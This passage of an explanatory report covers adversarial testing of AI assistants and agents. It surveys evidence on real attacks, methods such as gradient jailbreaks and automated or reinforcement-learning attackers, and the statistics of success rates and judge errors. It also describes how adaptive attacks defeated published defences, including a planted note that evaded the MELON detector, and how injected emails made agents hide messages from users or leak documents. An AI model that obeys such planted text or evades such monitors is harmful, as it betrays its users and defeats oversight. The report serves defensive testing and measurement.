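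An attack on an assistant's memory is even harder to trace. Microsoft explains that a link can open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, so one click can plant something in the assistant's memory. The effect may appear weeks later in an unrelated conversation, when the victim has little reason to connect it to the link.

Vendors see only their own customers. Microsoft's percentages leave out AI systems that run on Amazon's or Google's cloud, or on a company's own servers, where the mix of attacks may be different. Anthropic can watch what people do with Claude, but not what they do with a model on their own computers. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, got its attack scripts from an openly available model on a server the attacker controls, so no AI company would have seen the traffic. Microsoft also sells the kind of AI-based defences it advises defenders to invest in, which is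 another reason to want the totals behind its percentages.

Surveys have the opposite problem, because respondents can report too much. IBM's category of "an attack on AI models or applications" could cover anything from a carefully built prompt injection to a stolen password for a chatbot's settings page. IBM also found that 92% of the organisations with such an attack lacked proper access controls for AI. This would be evidence that missing controls contribute to attacks only if organisations without an attack had better controls. If 90% of those organisations lacked them too, the figure would be almost no evidence of a cause.

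Threat reports also list laboratory demonstrations alongside real intrusions. Help Net Security calls PromptLock an experimental prototype, while Security Boulevard reports that Verizon highlighted it as the first AI-powered ransomware, among developments that amounted to a "point of no return". A reader can mistake such a list of developments for a list of attacks, even if nothing in it is invented.

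Microsoft is more careful with its most striking example, in which two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network without human help. It points out that the network had no defenders. It says laboratories demonstrated full autonomy between April and June 2026, and dates the first autonomous attacks in the real world to July. It adds that the volume of attacks run by AI remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions. The National CIO Review's *Security in 2026* is less careful. It groups a flaw that researchers found in AI tools with a reported espionage campaign, and presents both as new ways attackers are exploiting AI systems, although the flaw shows what could go wrong with an AI system and the campaign used one to attack somebody else.

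### Do real attackers use the methods in academic papers?

Much academic research on attacking AI involves mathematics that few criminals would use. In a typical gradient attack, the researcher calculates how small changes to an input would shift the model's output, then makes the changes that help the attack most. This usually requires a copy of the model or many queries to it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 position paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, argues from case studies that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tricks instead. If that is right, a law that requires tests against the attacks in academic papers could make companies spend money on the wrong defences.

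Recent cases mostly support the argument. The attackers behind s1ngularity poisoned some software packages and then changed a few settings. The browser extension copied chats much as older malicious extensions copied passwords. In the AI-run intrusions Microsoft has seen, the attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services with known flaws. Microsoft's red team also thinks AI makes existing routes easier to find and use rather than creating a new class of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) quotes a remark from the report, apparently by Microsoft's testers, that "most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI". As red teams have done for years, they exploit the excessive access that organisations give to accounts.

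The Azure figures are less one-sided. Jailbreaks and abuse of tools and agents together made up 28% of the activity. Both are specific to AI, but neither requires advanced mathematics. A jailbreak can be a paragraph of ordinary English, as GTG-1002's cover story was. Prompt injection began as a research topic, and criminals can easily copy it because the whole attack is text. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote mainly about classifiers such as phishing detectors, before ChatGPT had made language models a common target. Their argument holds up better for gradient-based attacks than for academic research in general.

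IBM's survey has the most surprising evidence on the other side. The costliest attacks on AI in its 2026 report were model inversions, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct private training data. Model inversion has been a largely academic attack. Criminals may have started using it, but it's hard to see how most victims would know, because an inversion can look like a long series of ordinary questions and leaves the original data in place. Some respondents may have ticked "model inversion" because private data had come out of an AI system in some way.

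The difficulty of an attack matters more here than where it was first published. Attackers avoid difficult methods because easy ones still work, but AI is making the difficult ones easier. Microsoft reports that finding a software flaw and weaponizing it now often takes little more than a well-written prompt. The same could happen to attacks on AI models, in which case attackers would quite suddenly start using methods that nobody uses in practice today. For now, a tester with a limited budget should probably start with hostile links, emails, excessive permissions and stolen credentials, and leave gradient attacks for systems where a failure would do serious damage.

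### Frequency, harm and trend

People attack AI systems outside laboratories, as Microsoft's records and IBM's survey both indicate, and it would be strange if attackers ignored software with access to so much private data. The five sources in the table can't show how often attacks succeed across all the AI systems in use, because they include neither a count of successful attacks nor a count of systems. "One in five" is the best available number, but it is probably a poor guide to a typical company, since it comes from organisations with recent breaches and depends on how each respondent understood the question.

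The evidence on harm is a little better, because someone has counted the victims and losses in some cases. But the numbers depend on what is counted. Help Net Security reports more than 600,000 installs and almost 10,000 organisations for the extension that harvested AI chats. Microsoft's summary for security managers reports nearly 900,000 installs and more than 20,000 business customers, but for several extensions. In both cases, an install doesn't prove that data was stolen.

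IBM puts the average loss at $6.07 million for a model inversion and $5.89 million for a prompt injection. The global average for all breaches was $4.4 million in IBM's previous report, which covered 600 organisations, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025). If the 2026 sample was about as large, about 120 organisations reported an attack on AI, and the average for each method is based on only some of them. One or two huge losses could therefore change an average substantially. IBM also highlighted these two methods because they were the most expensive, so they don't represent attacks on AI in general.

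The evidence is weakest on trends. IBM's share rose from 13% in its 2025 report to roughly 20% in 2026. With 600 organisations in each sample, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large, but the respondents aren't a random sample, and more of them had AI systems to attack by 2026. They may also have become quicker to blame AI. Microsoft's *Governments and Policymakers Executive Summary* (2025) described attackers as increasing their use of prompt injection and data poisoning, but gave no figure comparable with this year's shares.

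ENISA's last two editions show that a change in how incidents are counted can look like a rise in attacks. The previous edition covered July 2024 to June 2025 and nearly 4,900 incidents, according to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* (2025). ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* (2025) attributes 77% of them to denial-of-service attacks, which leaves about 1,100 other incidents. The same calculation for the 2026 edition leaves about 4,000. The two periods share six months, so other attacks are unlikely to have more than tripled between them. ENISA probably changed which incidents it collects or how it classifies them. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, says better monitoring likely explains why some kinds of crime make up a larger share of its latest figures.

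Attacks on AI systems may well grow. Microsoft reports that 88% of enterprises are experimenting with agents and that 82% of leaders plan to use them more widely within 12 to 18 months. As more agents get access to mail and files, attackers have more to gain. But this is a forecast based on exposure, and a government that wants to know whether attacks are rising will need someone to count them the same way two years in a row. Microsoft could do this for Azure by repeating its breakdown next year, with totals included and successful attacks listed separately.

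## How is an adversarial test carried out and scored?

To find out whether its own AI system would withstand an attack, an organisation has to attack the system or hire someone to do so. It can't learn this from threat reports. The email assistant from the earlier example can read a user's inbox, search old messages and send new ones. It is a good case to follow through such a test because an attacker could both manipulate its model and misuse its tools.

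### Before the first attack

The owner and the testers first agree on a threat model. For the email assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who knows an employee's address, has no account at the company, can send unlimited emails and wants the takeover documents. Sinha and colleagues recommend making the threat model as specific as possible and basing it on records of real attacks and the system's own logs. They also recommend that the owner estimate each asset's value and how likely an attacker is to target it, because a red team can't try everything. Research on jailbreaks often skips this step. A researcher can spend months raising a jailbreak's success rate by a few points without checking whether a web search would turn up the same information.

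Next they write the rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do. For the email assistant, the rules might limit the test to dummy mailboxes, forbid messages to real customers and require the testers to stop if real data leaves the company. The rules also cover when the testers may publish and what legal protection they have. Sinha and colleagues point out that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, covers only open models, partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful queries.

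The owner also decides how much access testers get. Black-box testers get only the interface that any customer uses, while white-box testers also get the model's parameters, or weights. Grey-box testers might see the assistant's instructions, its list of tools or the reasoning it produces before it answers. Extra access usually lets testers find more in the same time, though few real attackers have it. Giving too little access is a worse mistake than giving too much. For example, anyone can download the weights of an open model, so testing it only through a chat window would miss attacks that are available to everybody. A company that rents its model may have no weights to offer, and whether a regulator can demand them from the developer depends on the law.

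### How testers produce attacks

Expert manual testing is the oldest method. Experts study how the product works, guess where it will fail and test those guesses. They are good at finding new kinds of failure and at combining a weakness in the model with one in the software around it, as the EchoLeak attack did. One convincing example is enough to show that a weakness exists, even without a success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call such an example an "existence proof". But manual testing is slow and expensive, and Srivastava and colleagues add that human testers can be inconsistent and overlook some routes of attack.

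A fixed attack set is a list of prompts that anyone can run again. It is cheap to run and useful for comparing two versions of a product or checking that an old flaw hasn't come back. But developers can train their models on a published list, and attackers can use prompts that aren't on it. Lempinen and colleagues count heavy reliance on such lists among the limitations of garak, a well-known scanner for language models. The language of the list also matters. Srivastava and colleagues describe a Chinese test set that exposed weaknesses English sets had missed.

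Gradient attacks optimise an input against a model's internals, so testers need the model's weights. The best-known version for language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). A program adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request, then swaps them, round by round, for ones that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used twenty added tokens and 250 rounds. The resulting string often looks like gibberish. This method is good for testing how well a model withstands a very capable attacker. Testers sometimes build a string on an open model and then try it on a closed one, though it may not work there.

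A second model can also write the attacks. It sends a prompt, revises it based on the target's answer, and repeats the process, using only the public interface. Lempinen and colleagues automated a multi-message version in which the supposed user asks for help preventing some harm and so gets the target to explain how the harm is done. They ran 25 such conversations against nine recent models, and all nine were vulnerable to some degree. These attacks read like ordinary language and require few resources, but they are probably no more inventive than the model that writes them.

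Testers can also train the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack works and so makes similar attacks more likely. This is useful against agents, where an attack may succeed only after dozens of steps. It requires a lot of computing power and a copy of the target that the model can attack repeatedly. If an automated judge assigns the rewards, the model may learn to fool the judge instead of the target.

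Public competitions, like the one at DEF CON in 2023, offer points or prizes for successful attacks. They attract people with more varied languages, jobs and ideas than any company's red team has. But entrants try whatever scores points, and they stop when the event ends, so the share of attempts that succeed is a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed. The attacks themselves are often the most valuable result, and researchers have turned some of them into fixed test sets.

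These methods work best together. The owner of the email assistant could run a fixed set of tests after every change, leave an automated attacker running between changes, and pay experts to look for problems the other two methods would miss. Srivastava and colleagues cite a review of red-team tests on 100 AI products, which similarly concluded that automation widens coverage but people are still essential.

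### Testing an agent

Testers examine a chatbot by typing prompts and reading the answers, but with the email assistant they take the place of a stranger who never talks to it. They build a copy of an employee's account, fill the inbox with ordinary mail and plant one hostile message. Then they give the assistant a normal task, such as summarising the morning's email, and record what it does. They should also run the task without the hostile message to check whether the assistant sometimes forwards documents by mistake.

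The test has to use the permissions that real users grant, because the possible harm depends on them. The result also depends on how the simulated user answers confirmation requests. OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask the user before certain actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. The test measures the agent alone if the simulated user approves every request, and the agent together with an unusually careful person if the simulated user refuses anything unexpected. Testers should probably report both results.

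Testers score the attack by what the assistant does. The attack succeeds if the takeover documents reach the outside address, whatever the assistant wrote to its user. A program can check this in the log of sent messages, which leaves much less room for argument than judging whether three paragraphs of text are harmful. The testers should also record near misses, such as an assistant that found the documents but didn't send them. They should record whether the user got his summary too, because an assistant that ignored all incoming mail would pass the security test but be useless.

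An attack on an agent may depend on several uncertain steps. Suppose an AI assistant opens a hostile email in 30% of tasks and, once it has opened the email, obeys it 5% of the time. The attack then succeeds in 1.5% of tasks (0.30 × 0.05). A tester who pastes the hostile text directly into the model would measure 5%, while one who leaves it in a crowded inbox would measure 1.5%. Both figures are correct, but for different threat models, because the first assumes that the model always reads the hostile text.

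### What an attack success rate counts

Testers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research point out that the name is misleading, because the rate usually counts the attacker's goals rather than attempts. Suppose testers try 50 forbidden requests 100 times each. Ten of the requests get a harmful answer once, and the other 40 never do. Only 10 of the 5,000 attempts worked, or 0.2%, but the testers can report 20% because 10 of the 50 requests got a harmful answer.

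Some comparisons between jailbreaks are unfair because one method gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, and 31% for another method, GCG. The study's method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while GCG got one answer. In their own experiment on a smaller Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak. They asked 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent effectiveness can come from repetition.

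Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on one model by changing the number of tries. An attack that rewords the request led one that wraps it in layers of fiction by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 points when both were limited to five answers per request. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewording attack ran, so the limit on answers may not account for the whole reversal.

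*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable an attack is by a stricter standard, counting a request as broken only if every attempt works. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time, but all five succeed only 3% of the time. The owner of the email assistant should care more about the lenient standard, since a thief needs to get the documents only once.

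The list of requests matters as well. Some of the 160 questions were hardly harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that, of the ten questions about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered, seven might and two wouldn't. A high success rate on questions like these doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

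If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 attempts it is about 95%.

The same formula shows how little a clean result proves. Suppose the testers try an attack n times and it always fails. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with this, they look for the value at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

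(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts with no successes, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so an attacker who sends 100 emails could still be more likely than not to get in. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes.

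Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that never appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. This is also true of AI tests. If testers detect only 80% of successful attacks, the bound after 300 attacks reported as failed is about 1.25% rather than 1%.

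Independence is a strong assumption, and real tests break it in several ways:

- **Requests differ in difficulty.** If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts each will break about 63% of them. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but only 1% of requests will ever break.
- **Attackers learn.** Someone who reads each refusal and rewrites his email may have a much better chance on the hundredth try than on the first. The formula then underestimates him.
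- **Some repeats aren't new attempts.** A model set to give its most likely answer every time will usually repeat itself, so 300 copies of the same prompt amount to one test.
- **The system may react.** The owner may block a sender after ten suspicious emails, or update the model halfway through the test.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried. A bound calculated from 300 failed attacks by English email doesn't cover emails in Welsh or hostile calendar invitations.

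Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with differences in difficulty. Instead of one p, they estimate how the chance of success varies across requests, using a flexible curve called a beta distribution. From a test with n attempts per request, they then predict the success rate at a larger number, N:

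rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

α comes from the fitted curve, and a small α means that many requests are very hard to break. If 100 attempts break 40% of requests and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or about 76%. If all requests were equally difficult, the prediction would be 99% (1 − 0.6^10).

In the paper's experiments, 100 attempts per request were enough to predict an attack's success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the introduction gives 1.25), against about 12 for a simpler method. Which attack works better can also depend on the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text started behind a rival but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. The paper's prediction formula assumes that attempts on the same request are independent, so it doesn't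 cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

### How judges get it wrong

Testers have to decide whether each answer counts as a successful attack. People can read a few hundred answers, but an automated test may produce hundreds of thousands, so testers use an automated judge. The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Other judges are classifiers trained on human ratings, or language models given written scoring instructions.

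Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models and scored them with one judge of each type. The table gives the average success rates for three of the attacks.

| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a rarely used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrapping it in layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
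| Rewording it with persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked as the strongest of the eight attacks when answers were scored by phrase matching, and as the weakest when they were scored by a language model. Nguyen and colleagues read the final answers from one target and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These answers didn't refuse the request, but they didn't help with it either. The study shows that judges disagree widely, but it can't show which one is right in general because it used only 50 requests and nobody checked its language-model judge against human ratings.

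A judge can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real success, or it can flag a failure as a success. On average, the measured rate is

(share of successes flagged × true rate) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can make two equally weak systems look different. In their example, attacks on both systems succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge flags 90% of successes and 30% of failures for the first, and 76% of successes and 16% of failures for the second. Judges do misclassify some models' answers more often than others'. For example, researchers noticed that judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

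False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of successes and 5% of failures. The measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 5.9%, so roughly five in six of the reported successes are false. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the testers count an attack on a request as successful when any of 100 attempts is flagged, they will report success on 63% of requests even if the model never produced anything harmful.

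*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests commonly used judges against 6,642 human-labelled answers. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that makes many randomly altered attempts looked strongest, but it was the weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Accuracy over all answers would therefore be higher than the title suggests. The errors still matter, because flagged answers are the ones counted as successful attacks. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

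Judges can also make a system look too safe. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Some judges passed every harmful answer that had been deliberately altered. Newer judges may do better, but a low attack success rate isn't good evidence of security if nobody has checked the judge's accuracy.

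A careful tester has people label a random sample of the judge's decisions, including answers that it didn't flag. With both error rates known, he can turn the formula round:

true rate ≈ (measured rate − share of failures flagged) ÷ (share of successes flagged − share of failures flagged)

In the example above, this is (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), which gives back the true 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's assumed rates. If the judge flags 5.5% of failures instead of 5%, the estimate falls by more than half. The 92% accuracy that Lempinen and colleagues measured for their judge also may not carry over to another test, so the tester needs separate labels for each system and type of attack.

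### Report, repair and retest

A useful report lets the owner repeat the attack. It describes the threat model, the access, the exact version of the system and its settings, the number of attempts per goal, the definition of success and the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often don't clearly define the success rate they report, and that this can be fixed later only if the testers logged individual attempts. For the email assistant, "the attack succeeded in 3 of 200 tasks, with sending allowed and the user approving every request" is more informative than "1.5%".

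The testers are responsible for demonstrating a flaw and describing its risk fairly, and the system's owner is responsible for working with them on a fix. Other companies may also need to know about the flaw. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

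Some findings have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating each of these as a class of weakness and recording each specific way to exploit it separately. For example, the owner of the email assistant may never be able to stop the model from sometimes obeying planted instructions, but he can stop the assistant from sending documents to new addresses without asking. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming is merely a performance unless organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problems.

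The retest needs enough attempts to detect a failed repair. If an attack worked 5% of the time before the fix, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time even if the fix did nothing (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). About 60 failed attempts in a row are needed to bring the upper 95% confidence bound on the attack's success rate down to 5%, and more are needed to show an improvement. The testers should also reword the attack, since the repair may block only the original email. Srivastava and colleagues recommend another round whenever the application's structure changes, which for the email assistant could mean a new tool or a new model.

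### OpenAI's continuous programme for Atlas

The resignation email came from a programme that repeats most of these steps automatically. In OpenAI's case, "continuous" means an ongoing search for attacks combined with repeated retraining of the browser agent. OpenAI's account from December 2025 describes this cycle:

1. OpenAI trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. The model's task is to get the browser agent to do something harmful, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer.
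2. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator works out how the browser agent would behave if it came across the text, and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model studies this record, revises the injection and runs the simulation again. It does this several times before it settles on a final attack.
4. When it finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to ignore such instructions, concentrating on the attacks that currently work.
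5. Engineers use the records to improve the defences around the model, including monitoring and the safety instructions in its prompt.
6. OpenAI releases the new version to users, and the search continues against it. If the company sees outsiders using a new technique, it can add that to the search.

The attacking model has an advantage over real attackers because it sees the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. According to OpenAI, it has led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated tests produced a particular phrase or a single unwanted action. It also found strategies that had not come up in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. These results are a good reason to use automated attackers alongside human ones, although OpenAI doesn't report what the human testers found that the model missed.

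OpenAI didn't publish how often attacks on the agent succeeded before or after retraining, how many were attempted, or how often its method for judging success was wrong, so readers can't tell how much safer the update made Atlas. An agent trained against one attacker may also learn to resist that attacker's habits and little else. OpenAI could check this by testing the agent on attacks kept out of training, or by having testers who had no part in the programme make the same number of attempts against the old and new versions. OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved, and advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need.

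## How much does a test result prove, and for how long?

A company might use a test result to claim that its AI system has a flaw, that it has fixed a flaw, or that the system is secure. One successful attack proves that a flaw exists, as long as the judge scored it correctly. Proving that a fix works requires trying the old attack and reworded versions of it many times. Proving security would mean ruling out every attack that anyone in the threat model could carry out, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

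A company can't prove its system is secure by finding and fixing flaws, because it doesn't know how many its testers missed. Suppose two teams test the email assistant separately. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 flaws are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 15 may be about a quarter of the total, which would be 60. The teams found 30 different flaws, so about 30 would remain after the company fixed those. The real number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to find the same easy flaws.

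Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". If so, how much a clean result proves depends on how hard the testers tried to break the system.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection usually test them on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general attack program not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack after each failure. Some of the attacks came from programs, including one that repeatedly had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. Others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

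The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, "prompt sandwiching", repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence, and the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%.

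Tests of a defence called MELON show how an attacker can use knowledge of a defence's design. MELON runs each task twice, and the second time it instructs the agent only to summarise the material it has read. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% of the time when given the details. One of its attacks included a note telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the other instructions. The agent therefore carried out the attack only in the first run, so MELON found no repeated actions to flag.

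Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, so errors by automated judges can't explain these results. But they tested whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In the tests of filters, the attacking program also received the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending emails usually wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

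The original near-zero figures may have been accurate for the listed attacks. They were evidence that the defences stopped known attacks, but readers could easily mistake them for evidence of security. Passing an automated adaptive test doesn't prove security either. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people had a chance to find each attack, but real attackers have the same advantage.

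### What public competitions found

*The Attacker Moves Second* is mostly about research defences, which few companies use. In two competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, people attacked models from the leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the larger competition, which lasted from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sponsored it with several developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes worth $171,800. In one scenario, they tried to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records.

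The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%. The rate per target behaviour was 100%, because someone got every model to break every kind of rule in the test. A developer could truthfully quote any of these figures as the success rate.

Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's own tests of a more recent model. A company that tests its email assistant only through the chat window is therefore likely to underestimate the risk.

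An automated judge scored the attacks first, and participants could appeal to AISI's experts. They had little reason to appeal a false success, so some may remain in the total. The researchers applied a stricter judge before choosing 4,700 attacks for a permanent test set. On that set, a single attempt succeeded on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. The attacks were hand-picked, so the figures show what an attacker with a good collection could do in the spring of 2025.

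*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which AISI also sponsored and helped to design. It covered only indirect injection, and the attacker had to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent mail. A planted marketing email makes the agent mark an important deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary.

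In this competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which makes the ranking fairer. This is particularly important because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper.

Even 0.5% is less reassuring than it sounds, because participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes against each model also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. But many successes were near copies of each other. In one template, participants told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. Small variations on this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

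Dziemian and colleagues gave participants more information than most real attackers would have, letting them see the conversation and telling them exactly which action to trigger. They therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that use a single planted text. The rates don't cover an attacker who sends several emails and adjusts each one to the agent's response.

### Can buyers compare system cards?

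Developers publish much of their own test data in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on attacks from Gray Swan's indirect-injection competitions. Anthropic published its figures in July in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

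| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5.5% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 8.5% |

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different tests, so a buyer can't conclude from them that Opus 5 is about four times as hard to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one test and 27.0% in the other, so the choice of attacks, scenarios or settings made a difference of seven percentage points. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in roughly the first four months of 2026. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator.

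Sol was in both tests, so it allows a rough comparison of Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's test, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's on OpenAI's. Opus 5 is therefore probably more robust than Astra against attacks like these. This assumes that the ratios would be about the same on a shared test, and they may not be, because models have different weak points.

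OpenAI's 8.5% is for a version of Astra with its safeguards on, so the comparison is fair only if Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with its safeguards on. Safeguards can make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked through a graphical interface, the attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time after 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The type of task can matter even more. In a restricted coding environment, the same 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 all failed, even without safeguards. On the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A developer could truthfully publish only the coding result, but an office that wanted an agent to click through web pages would learn almost nothing from it.

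Results for the same model also depend on who chose the attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but that figure includes beginners' failures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports higher rates on a Gray Swan benchmark that used only "very strong" attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time.

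Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's test of browser agents, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* raises the possibility that the problem is solved. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets online, 0 out of 129 would be consistent with attacks succeeding in about 2.3% of those situations, and attackers don't pick pages at random.

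OpenAI's internal test shows a similar problem. The share of indirect injections that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. On the Gray Swan attacks, the improvement over Sol was only about threefold. One likely reason is that the internal test uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI trains its models against. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI deals with this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it didn't use in training.

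Even outside attacks may be partly familiar to the models. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the competition data on its own models so that the developer can improve them. This is a good use of the data, but a model trained on it may do better on a benchmark built from the same competition than against new attackers. A buyer comparing two models for a particular job would do better to have an independent tester run both with the same tools, safeguards and number of attempts, using attacks that neither developer has seen.

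### Why results expire

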